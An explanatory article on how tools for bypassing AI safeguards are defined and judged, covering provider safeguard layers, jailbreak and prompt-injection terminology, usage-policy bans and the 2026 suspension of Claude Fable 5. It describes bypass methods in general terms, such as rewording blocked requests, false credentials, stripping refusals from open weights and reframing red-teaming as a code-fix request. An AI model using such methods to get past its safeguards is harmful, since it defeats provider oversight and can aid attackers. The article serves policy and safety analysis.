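# How tools for bypassing AI safety measures are defined and judged

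## AI safety measures and the tools used to get past them

A tool for bypassing AI safety measures is a program, a collection of prompts, an altered model or a paid service that gets an AI system to do something its provider built it to refuse. Fraudsters and extortionists use these tools, and so do engineers who look for weaknesses in AI systems to fix them. The two groups often use the same software. AI providers, platforms that host code and models, courts and legislatures need a way to distinguish tools for abuse from tools for testing.

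The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer typed requests, write software and, increasingly, operate other programs. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to them over the internet. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in. Providers therefore add safety measures, or safeguards, meaning anything they put in place to stop harmful use.

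### The layers around a commercial model

AI providers combine several kinds of safeguards. Anthropic lists four in a post on the protections of its Claude Fable 5 model: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar combination for its Astra model, with trained refusals, classifiers, and after-the-fact detection and disruption of threats. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI companies set up, divides safeguards mainly into measures inside the model and measures in the system around it.

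Trained refusals are built into the model itself. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and the provider adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones, which include refusals of dangerous requests. This training produces a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so the model may answer an oddly worded request that it would refuse if worded plainly. Providers try to close such gaps by attacking the model themselves and training it on the attacks that worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, this helps only to a limited extent, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One crowd-sourced exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

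Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run beside the main model, check requests and answers, and block those they flag as dangerous. A provider can run several at once, each for one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes classifiers that trigger extra instructions to the model, which steer its answer away from, for example, spam or malware. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. One result, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that an updated classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model.

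Access controls determine who can use which model and with what safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June 2026, share the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. An answer that Mythos 5 is intended to give can therefore be a safety failure if it comes from Fable 5.

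Anthropic monitors use over longer periods by summarizing individual exchanges and searching the summaries for activity that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. It also watches hacker forums and messaging platforms for signs of misuse, and tries to stop people from opening fraudulent accounts. When it finds a pattern of misuse, it can warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that enforcement against suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, and that some misuse is hard to detect.

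The case for stacking these measures, known as defence in depth, is that each is imperfect and an attacker has to get past all of them. They are also partly independent. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's protections, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that talking the model out of its refusals does not switch off the classifiers, which operate separately. Whether the researcher's result counts as a jailbreak is also disputed. How well the combined measures hold up against a determined attacker is less certain. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure is from November 2025, before the current generation of models and safeguards.

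### What is left after a download

All of this applies only when the provider runs the model on its own computers. Some providers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, for anyone to download. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done so, and OpenAI did in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models. Little of the protection remains once the weights are public, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out for each safeguard.

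A provider can ship a classifier alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can easily leave it out. Access controls on individual users stop working once the model is downloaded. So does central monitoring, since the provider cannot see what happens on someone else's machine and has no account to close. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a person who downloads the model and changes nothing will still meet them, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues hold that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough retraining on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this tedious.

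Keeping a whole field of dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more lasting measure, because the model has much less to reveal once its refusals are gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that such filtering resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite good results for broad scientific domains but poor ones for narrow topics, and one version of filtering that was ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering also does little to preserve a model's refusals, and it may suit cybersecurity badly, because knowledge useful for attack is hard to separate from knowledge useful for defence.

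A provider also cannot take back a published model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does not remove copies on private disks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for this reason.

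Some providers make the distinction between the two kinds of model less clear by letting customers retrain a closed model through a paid service, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Researchers have used this kind of retraining to draw harmful behaviour out of closed models too, although the provider can monitor the process and stop it.

### Bypass, jailbreak and prompt injection

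A bypass, in the broad sense, is any way of getting past a safety measure, whether by wording a request cleverly, altering the software around the model or retraining the model itself. A jailbreak usually means something narrower, a bypass that works through what someone sends to the model. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing, by its own teams and by outside organisations including government bodies, had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also said it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Both statements are a provider's account of its own product, but the second goes against Anthropic's commercial interest and fits the independent evidence.

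Prompt injection, a related technique, means getting a model to follow a piece of text as an instruction against the wishes of whoever set the system up. The text may come from the user, or from a web page or email that the model reads during a task. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI systems, gives the example of a planted instruction that causes a customer-support chatbot with access to billing records to disclose another customer's transactions. This can be a serious breach even if the model produces nothing dangerous in itself. A jailbreak targets the provider's limits on what the model will do for anyone, while a prompt injection targets whose instructions the model follows, though one message can do both.

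Even organisations that publish definitions use "jailbreak" in different ways. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on jailbreaks, *LLM Jailbreak*, covers changes to a model's weights or safety mechanisms as well as prompting. Another entry, *Manipulate AI Model*, also covers changes to weights, so a single act can fall under both. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting, which excludes changes to weights, and treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note from January 2024, Willison complained that the US standards agency NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in its taxonomy. NIST (2025) has since issued a newer edition of the taxonomy, with a glossary intended to make the terminology more consistent.

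These differences can change what a rule covers. If a company forbids "jailbreaking" without defining it, a person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model breaks the rule under MITRE's definition, but probably not under Anthropic's, because that person hasn't prompted the model in an unusual way. Using "bypass" for the wide sense and "jailbreak" for the narrow one avoids this ambiguity.

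### Techniques, tools and services

A technique is a way of doing something, and it may exist only as a paragraph in a research paper. A tool packages a technique so that other people can use it without working it out for themselves. With a service, somebody else runs the package for the customer for a fee. Each step from technique to tool to service lowers the skill a user needs. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a jailbreak a higher score if it is easy to obtain and if turning it into an attack takes little expertise with language models.

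Tools for bypassing safety measures come in five main forms.

- A prompt collection is a set of texts, often public and free, that people have found to work as jailbreaks on one model or another.
- An automated tester is a program that sends a model large numbers of trial prompts and records which of them drew an answer the model should have refused.
- An altered client program or proxy is software that takes the place of the provider's own app, or stands between the user and the model, and changes what passes between them.
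- A refusal-removed model is an open-weight model that someone has modified so that it no longer declines harmful requests.
- A paid "no filter" service sells access to a model on the promise that it will answer anything.

Different forms of these tools leave different traces. Prompt collections and automated testers work through text, so a provider that runs the model can see the attempts and may recognise them. A model whose refusals have been removed needs no jailbreak. Its user asks a plain question on a private computer, and the bypass happened earlier, when someone modified the weights. A paid service may use an altered model, a stock of jailbreaks or only an ordinary chatbot with exaggerated advertising, and the customer may be unable to find out which.

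MITRE notes that people often publish working prompts openly and share altered models in public registries such as Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so an altered model can do grave harm even when people obtain it openly.

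### One program, two users

Suppose a provider's safety staff run an automated tester overnight, with the company's permission, against a model close to release. In the morning they pass the successful prompts to colleagues, who use them to retrain the model and tighten the classifiers. This is red teaming, and the training against known attacks described above depends on it. A month later, an extortionist downloads the same program, runs it against the same model and keeps the successful prompts to get help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The code is identical in both cases, and the prompts and the log of results may be too.

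Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that any system that judges a request by its content alone will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful ones through, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them and why. He proposes verifying credentials, such as a person's employer or university, and releasing sensitive kinds of answer only to those whose credentials match. Anthropic takes a similar view of penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system with its owner's consent. It says legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Until it has better ways to limit such work to people it knows to be trustworthy, it intends to block the whole category in Fable 5, including requests from honest testers.

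Credentials can help a provider assess a particular account holder. They are much less useful to a platform deciding whether to keep the testing tool available for download. The platform has the program, its description and perhaps some idea of its audience, but it doesn't know whether a particular download is for a safety team or an extortionist. A court may know a good deal about one defendant and still have to decide what the tool is in general.

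Anyone judging such a tool therefore has to decide whether there was a bypass at all, given that safeguards also block a good deal of harmless work; whether bypassing is the tool's main purpose or one use among several; and who may use it, and with whose permission.

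## What AI providers' rules prohibit

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all forbid users to bypass their models' safeguards, whatever the main purpose of the bypass or the tool used for it. A tester may bypass safeguards with the provider's approval, but without it breaks the rules just as an extortionist would. This approach suits a company dealing with its own customers, since it can grant or refuse approval as it likes. It works less well against people who make and distribute bypass tools, because the rules are contracts that bind only those who accept them.

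### The bans on bypassing

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, bars users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with the "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" of its products "without prior authorization". Anthropic gives jailbreaking, prompt injection and getting around the sign-up or log-in process as examples. The policy also forbids using several accounts to get around guardrails, returning through another account after a ban, and reselling access to Claude by unauthorised means.

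The word "intentionally" refers to intent to bypass a safety measure, not intent to do harm. A programmer whose odd debugging input happens to get past a classifier therefore doesn't break the rule, but a researcher who deliberately gets past the same classifier to report the flaw does.

OpenAI's ban is much shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, lists "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" as two separate forbidden uses, and neither entry mentions intent. Someone who runs an automated tester and gets only refusals has not circumvented any safeguard, but has still carried out unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic has no equivalent ban on testing as such. For individual users, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbids bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", again without mentioning intent.

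OpenAI's clause seems to have once included exceptions. In an older version, which survives in an unofficial copy from WiredWhite, OpenAI told users not to circumvent safeguards "unless supported by OpenAI", gave the experts in its red-teaming network as an example, and also exempted some research. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* has only the two bare phrases, which OpenAI kept unchanged in its 2026 revision. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI removed the exceptions and now relies on a general power to approve uses it otherwise forbids.

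Google's terms of service (2024) list "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" among the ways of abusing its services, with an exception for its own safety and bug testing programmes. The wording was still there on 31 July 2026, according to *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' independent record of companies' terms. Adversarial prompting usually means writing inputs meant to make a model fail, so an attempt can count as abuse even if the model refuses.

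Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) addresses the same conduct by barring users from generating or distributing content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". Someone who gets Google's Gemini model to write jailbreak prompts and then posts them would seem to break this rule even if nobody has used the prompts yet.

Microsoft's Product Terms, its contract for business customers, treat a bypass as a kind of intrusion. Customers may not try to gain unauthorised access to a service or disrupt it, "including by intentionally evading or disrupting restrictions in Metaprompts". A metaprompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A person can talk a model out of its trained refusals without touching any metaprompt, but a general ban on impairing the integrity of the service may cover such cases.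 Microsoft lists a wider range of safeguards where its own money is at stake. It promises to defend customers against some intellectual property claims over what its models produce, but a customer who has disabled or evaded the content filters, the metaprompt restrictions or "other safety systems" loses that protection. The consumer terms for Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, prohibit bypasses more explicitly. A version from April 2026 tells users not to engage in "prompt-based manipulation" or "jailbreaking".

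The last row of the table below covers a rule for software rather than users. Anthropic reviews the add-ons that developers want to list for use with Claude, and its Software Directory Policy (Anthropic, 2026) excludes any that help users bypass the model's guardrails.

| Rule | What it covers | State of mind | Exception for authorised work | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | The act of bypassing or interfering with guardrails | Intentional | Prior authorisation from Anthropic | Anyone who submits inputs, directly or through another company |
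| OpenAI, usage policies | The acts of circumventing safeguards and of unsolicited safety testing | None stated | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Users of OpenAI's services |
| Google, terms of service | The acts of jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection; services that encourage others to break the terms | None stated | Google's own safety and bug testing programmes | Users of Google services in general |
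| Google, generative AI policy | Generation or distribution of content that facilitates circumvention | None stated | Possible exceptions for science, education, art or public benefit | Users of the AI services that refer to the policy |
| Microsoft, product terms | The act of evading metaprompt restrictions; use of a service to assist or encourage this | Intentional | Limited testing, under a separate code of conduct | Business customers and people who use a service through them |
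| Anthropic, directory policy | Tools that evade guardrails or enable users to circumvent them | None stated | None stated | Developers who want a listing |

### Permission in place of purpose

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies do not contain the phrase "primary purpose", and Google's and Microsoft's bans do not use it either. This is probably because a provider can rarely tell from a request what the sender intends to do with the answer, but can easily check whether it gave the account permission.

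The four companies give permission in different ways. Anthropic requires authorisation in advance, but its bypass clause does not describe how to get it. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners after reviewing their identity, proposal, safeguards and commitments. Each exception applies only to that partner, use and set of conditions. Google points to its standing programmes, which a tester can look up.

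Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct for its business AI services has the most detailed exception. Customers may produce otherwise forbidden content solely to build or evaluate safety systems for their own use, to test Microsoft's generative AI within its published penetration testing rules, or to train models not to produce such content. They may use the resulting material only for internal evaluation and reporting. However, the exception lifts only the limits in the code of conduct. The ban on evading metaprompts is in a different document, and the penetration testing rules determine whether a test may evade them.

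Anthropic also has a generous exception for security research, but it does not cover bypassing Claude's safeguards. The policy's section on breaking into computers and networks permits research, testing and tool development on systems that the researcher owns, has the owner's permission to test, or can test under an authorised bug bounty or disclosure policy. The exception applies only to that section, and the bypass clause is in a separate one on abuse of Anthropic's platform. A researcher can therefore use Claude to look for security holes in a server she owns without asking anyone, but she needs Anthropic's approval to jailbreak Claude for that work.

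All of these rules apply to what a user does, and a safeguard's reaction is poor evidence of that. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some innocent requests, and its policy states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". Microsoft takes the same view of its filtering service. A customer does not break its code of conduct merely by sending harmful content to the filter in the course of normal use.

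The words "by itself" mean that Anthropic does not promise to ignore blocks, and a long run of them from one account could still count towards a suspicion of misuse. If Anthropic suspects that a user has broken the policy, it may warn the user, or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. It also offers verification programmes that give approved users adjusted safeguards for some cyber and life-science work, so some people who are blocked have done nothing wrong and can apply for access.

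### Tools "designed to" do harm

Anthropic judges some tools by their purpose. It forbids users from creating or promoting tools "designed to produce" sexual images of people without their consent. It also forbids them from building, improving, maintaining, marketing, selling or raising money for anything "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns", such as networks of fake accounts. The section on computer security has similar wording for tools that intercept communications and for automated tools that compromise many systems at once, in both cases without authorisation.

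Anthropic's bypass clause prohibits the act of bypassing guardrails without authorisation, rather than tools designed to defeat them. This affects what a developer can say in defence. Suppose a developer uses Claude to write a general photo editor, and some buyers use it to undress people in pictures. The developer can answer that the editor is for retouching holiday photographs, which is relevant because that rule concerns what a tool is designed to do. A developer who runs a jailbreak tool against Claude without authorisation breaches the bypass clause even if the tool is purely for testing.

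The bypass clause is narrower than the "designed to" clauses in another respect, because it covers only the act of bypassing. A person who writes a jailbreak tool but never uses it on an Anthropic product has not broken it. The clause also has no equivalent of the ban on marketing and fundraising that Anthropic applies to deceptive campaigns, so someone could widely advertise a jailbreak tool for Claude without breaching this clause.

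Other clauses partly fill this gap. Anthropic forbids using its products to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms", with no mention of intent or authorisation. A person who uses Claude to jailbreak a rival's chatbot clearly violates this clause. A person who only has Claude write the jailbreaking program probably does too, though the clause refers to circumventing guardrails and not to making tools. The ban on automated tools that compromise many systems might also apply, if getting a model to answer a forbidden question counts as compromising a system. That is doubtful when the model reveals nothing private and damages nothing.

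Microsoft comes closer to a purpose test for bypass tools, but only in the rules for its face-recognition service. The service includes a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph. Customers who build on the service must stop people from using their applications to develop programs that probe the check for weaknesses "for the purpose of bypassing" it. Customers may, however, recreate an attack themselves before they report a failure to Microsoft. Whether probing is acceptable therefore depends on its aim. Microsoft does not specify a "primary" or "sole" purpose, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a program meant both to bypass the check and to help report its failures.

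### From purpose to effect

What a rule prohibits can depend on whether it is based on a tool's purpose or its effect, as a change in Anthropic's rules for add-on software shows. Many of these add-ons are connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking a model to outside programs and data. Under an earlier policy that covered only MCP connectors, Anthropic refused to list those "designed to facilitate or easily enable" violations of its usage policy. Under the Software Directory Policy of April 2026, software must not "violate or facilitate violation of" the usage policy.

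This change removed two limits, the reference to design and the word "easily". The old sentence was ambiguous. It may have required the developer's design to aim at both things, or it may have prohibited any connector that easily enabled violations, even if nobody had planned that. On either reading, a developer could argue that misuse was neither planned nor easy.

A developer might build a connector that lets Claude send bulk e-mail, intending it for newsletters, and one customer might use it for scams. The developer could have made a good case that the connector complied with the old wording, but under the new wording it has facilitated a violation. Almost any useful connector could help somebody break the rules at some point, and the new wording sets no limit on how much help is allowed, so Anthropic's reviewers must in practice apply a limit that is not in the policy.

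The change was much smaller for bypass tools, because Anthropic already judged them by effect. The earlier policy had a separate rule against connectors that "enable users to circumvent Claude's safety guardrails", and that rule did not mention design. Anthropic kept the rule and extended it to system instructions and to sandboxes, which are closed environments where a model can run code safely. Neither version makes an exception for authorised testing. Read literally, the rule would require Anthropic to keep a testing tool out of its directory even if a company used it to attack Claude with Anthropic's permission.

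Purpose still matters in the review. Developers must document what their software is for, provide a test account and at least three working examples, and describe each function exactly as it works. The policy also forbids hidden or encoded instructions. A reviewer who finds a function missing from the description has good reason to be suspicious, whatever the developer claims the software is for. The policy tests for main purpose only in the case of advertising. Anthropic does not list software that "exists primarily as an advertising or promotional vehicle".

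Google made a similar change in December 2024. An earlier edition of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* listed "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", which implied intent. The policy now covers content that facilitates circumvention, whatever its author intended.

A rule based on effect is simpler to apply, since the reviewer can run the software and see what happens. But it treats legitimate testing tools and criminal ones alike. That is tolerable in a directory, where the developer can at worst lose a listing. The same wording would be much harder to justify in a law that could send the developer to prison.

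### A toolmaker without an account

Each of these rules applies only to people who have some relationship with the provider. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's app. Individuals agree to OpenAI's terms by using its services, and companies that sign up agree to its *Business Terms*, which incorporate the usage policies. Developers must accept the terms of Anthropic's directory only if they want to be listed in it.

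These rules don't apply to a toolmaker who never uses the provider's service. A programmer might read the published research on jailbreaks, write a program that automates them and post it on a code-hosting site without opening an Anthropic account or sending Claude a message. The programmer would have broken none of Anthropic's terms, though anyone who ran the program against Claude would have. Anthropic could close those users' accounts, but the program would remain available to others.

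Most toolmakers probably test what they write, which requires using the service and accepting its terms. Even then, only the testing breaches the terms, not the publication. Anthropic's usual sanctions would cut off the toolmaker's access to Claude but would not affect copies of the tool already in circulation.

Microsoft and Google have tried to extend their rules to people who help others break them. Microsoft forbids customers to use its online services "to assist or encourage anyone" to break the acceptable use rules. As written, this covers only help or encouragement given through those services, so encouragement on another company's forum seems to fall outside it.

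Google's version is broader. Its 2024 terms forbid "providing services that encourage others to violate these terms" and cover Search, Maps and Gmail as well as its AI products. A toolmaker who has never used Gemini may well have accepted them years ago when signing up for Gmail. ConductAtlas reports that a revision in April 2026 also expressly applied the terms to people who are not signed in, though it is unclear whether a court would hold them to it. The word "services" describes a paid jailbreaking website well but a free list of prompts poorly.

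OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to help train competing models, whether they do the work themselves, do it for another party or have someone else do it for them. It also requires companies that give third parties direct access to its models to get approval first. OpenAI says it has the training rules because a rival model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A good jailbreak tool arguably also gives people a model's abilities without its safeguards, but OpenAI has no comparable clause for people who make one.

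A provider of open weights relies on a licence to restrict use, because users need no account to run the model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which accompanies a set of downloadable medical models, prohibits attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. It also prohibits efforts to "intentionally drive" the models or their derivatives, which include models with refusals removed, to act against the policy. Removing refusals may not itself break the policy, since "safety filters" could mean only classifiers. In that case, the person who removes them would not be in violation until someone intentionally drove the altered model to do something the policy forbids. Google would have trouble noticing a violation under either reading.

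A provider can act against a toolmaker who has not accepted its terms only by persuading the tool's host to take it down or by finding a law that applies without a contract.

### Broad clauses and exact ones

The argument for clauses as short as OpenAI's is that they let a provider use its judgment and act quickly, suspending an account during an attack and working out the details later. Attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a list of forbidden methods would soon be out of date. People could also carry on while they argued over whether the list covered their method. The usual penalty is losing access to a commercial service, so these clauses need less precision than rules that carry a fine or a prison sentence.

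Providers would have much of this discretion even without broad bypass clauses. OpenAI can close an individual's account if it determines that the person's use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else, even if the person hasn't breached its terms. Microsoft can limit a customer's access to an AI service if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules. The companies would keep both powers under a more exact bypass clause, so the argument from speed is a weaker reason for broad clauses than it first appears.

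The main argument for exact clauses is that they let users know what is prohibited. Google (2024) gave users in Europe a similar reason for the May 2024 rewrite of its terms, saying it wanted to make them easier to understand. Naming jailbreaking and prompt injection helps with that. "Adversarial prompting" helps less because it could describe anything from an organised attack to a student's trick question.

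"Unsolicited safety testing" is even harder to interpret. The same OpenAI policy allows customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits it sets on training. Checking how often a model refuses dangerous requests is a form of evaluation, but it is also safety testing that OpenAI usually hasn't asked for. Microsoft, by contrast, requires its business customers to test their AI applications thoroughly and continuously, and gives them an exception so that they can.

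Vague clauses also weaken appeals, though providers do have some procedures. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google tells users when it confirms a violation and can restrict them for repeated violations. Users can appeal these restrictions through a link in the notice. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* states that the company weighs the severity of a violation and any earlier ones, "may" tell the user its reasons, and reverses its decision if an appeal succeeds. Microsoft commits to suspending an online service only as far as reasonably necessary, and normally with notice.

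A user accused of "circumventing our safeguards" can argue on appeal that it didn't happen or that OpenAI had approved it. The wording makes no exception for good motives, though OpenAI may choose to consider them. If OpenAI withholds its reasons, the user may not know which conversation to explain. Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their e-mail.

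A broad ban with precise exceptions would answer most of these objections. The provider could still act quickly against a new method, and an honest tester would know beforehand what to do and what to keep private. Microsoft's code of conduct comes closest to this, though a tester must read it together with two other documents. OpenAI could begin by defining "unsolicited safety testing", because a business that wants to check its own chatbot before launch cannot tell from that phrase whether it needs permission.

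## When a request counts as a bypass

A tool is for bypassing safeguards only if what people do with it counts as a bypass. Whether it counts depends on which of the three current definitions is used.

The simplest definition is based on the result. Someone has bypassed a safeguard if the system gives an answer the safeguard is meant to block. According to Kumari's newspaper guide *Explained*, Microsoft's threat researchers define a jailbreak this way, as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also judged by result. Anthropic had added guardrails to stop people from using Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and "that restriction was bypassed within days".

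Some definitions of a bypass depend on the method used to get the answer. Anthropic's phrase "unusual ways of prompting" defines it this way, and in its account of Fable 5's return Anthropic describes jailbreakers as tricking the classifiers. Under such a definition, lying to the model or presenting a forbidden request as fiction would count as a bypass, but asking a plain question would not, even if the answer were dangerous.

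Under a harm-based definition, a request is a bypass only if it unlocks a dangerous capability. Companies seldom define the word so narrowly, but they rank bypasses largely by harm. Anthropic relied heavily on the idea when the US government objected to Fable 5.

### Five cases

The three definitions agree about an extortionist who tricks a model into writing new ransomware. They often disagree about less extreme cases.

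| Case | By result | By means | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an innocent request that a classifier wrongly blocked | Yes, if the provider set the classifier to block such requests | No, if the new wording is honest | No |
| Giving true credentials | No, if the safeguard lets verified people through; yes, if it blocks everyone | No | Depends on the answer and who can copy the method |
| Giving false credentials | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the person obtains |
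| Extracting a system prompt | Only if someone meant to keep it secret | Usually | Rarely |
| Altering open weights on one's own machine | Yes | No | Depends on the model |

The most common case in ordinary work is rewording a blocked request. For example, a programmer asks for help with a crash, a classifier blocks the request, and she asks again in plainer words. If the classifier made a mistake, she has got past an error and received an answer her provider was willing to give. But Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so its classifier may have worked as intended. In that case, judged by the result, she has bypassed it, though she deceived nobody and gained nothing dangerous.

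When a user's credentials are true, whether a request counts as a bypass can depend on who checks them. A user who gets an answer through one of Anthropic's verification programmes is using the system as designed. If a penetration tester instead truthfully tells Fable 5 that her client has authorised the work, and the model writes the attack code she wants, this is a bypass by result, because Anthropic currently intends to block such work even for honest testers. It is not a bypass by means, because she told the truth. As for harm, her client loses nothing, but an extortionist could make the same claim to get attack code.

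False credentials come closest to a bypass under all three definitions. However, a forged employer's letter sent to a verification programme is a bypass but not a jailbreak, because it involves no prompting. A student who poses as a doctor to get a textbook explanation deceives the system but gets nothing dangerous from it.

A system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, is a model's standing instructions. People often extract one with the same tricks they would use to get a forbidden answer. But Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to stop anyone from extracting them, so extracting them bypasses no safeguard. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and wants to keep its own instructions private may consider extracting them a bypass.

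Defining a bypass by the method used works worst for open-weight models, because a hobbyist can remove the refusals from a downloaded model without deceiving anyone or typing a prompt. The harm depends on what the model can do and what is already available. The first altered copy of a much stronger model could do far more harm than one more altered copy of a weak model, which adds little to the thousands already online.

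Defining a bypass by its result is the best way to decide whether one happened, because this covers every method and doesn't require predicting the consequences. It does require knowing what the provider meant to block, and for whom. The method a person used is better treated as evidence about that person, since someone who lies to get past a safeguard usually knows it is there. Harm determines how urgent a response is.

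### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a case much like the programmer's reworded request took Anthropic's most capable models offline for more than two weeks. Most of the public detail about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified a number of security flaws in software, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check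 its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls to establish users' nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the directive, says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were few, minor and already known. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write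 the frontier AI rulebook* describes the technique as rephrasing a red-teaming exercise as a request to fix code.

On 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic still described the episode as routine defensive work and a borderline case for its safeguards. Defenders do write such demonstrations, often to prove that a flaw is real. But Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. In that respect, at least, the result seems to have been more than borderline.

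Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because Fable 5 might have found harder flaws in a different codebase. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and didn't describe in its post how it prompted the other models or how much help they needed.

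The Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard if the test is the result, and Anthropic itself later called their technique a bypass. The case is doubtful if the test is the means. Asking a model to fix code is a very ordinary request, but the researchers chose the wording to get past a refusal. If the test is harm and Anthropic's comparison is right, there was no bypass.

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying that standard across the industry would essentially stop all companies from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

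The argument is strong if officials acted only because a bypass existed, but they may have had a better reason. A narrow bypass had been found within three days of release, and nobody could have known by Friday evening whether the same approach would go further. The model was built on the same base as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a cautious official might want to stop access first and test afterwards.

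### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Its post gives no figure for how many more harmless requests are wrongly blocked as a result.

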